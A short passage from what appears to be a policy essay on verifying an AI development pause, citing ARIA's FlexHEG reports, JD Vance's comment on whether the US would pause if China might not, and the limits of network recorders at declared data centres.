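The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency supported some of this research by commissioning the 2025 FlexHEG reports. US Vice President JD Vance described the problem that verification is meant to solve when an interviewer asked whether the country would consider pausing AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well (quoted in Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*). Network recorders could help show whether China had paused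 at the data centres it declared, but inspectors would still have to find any others.
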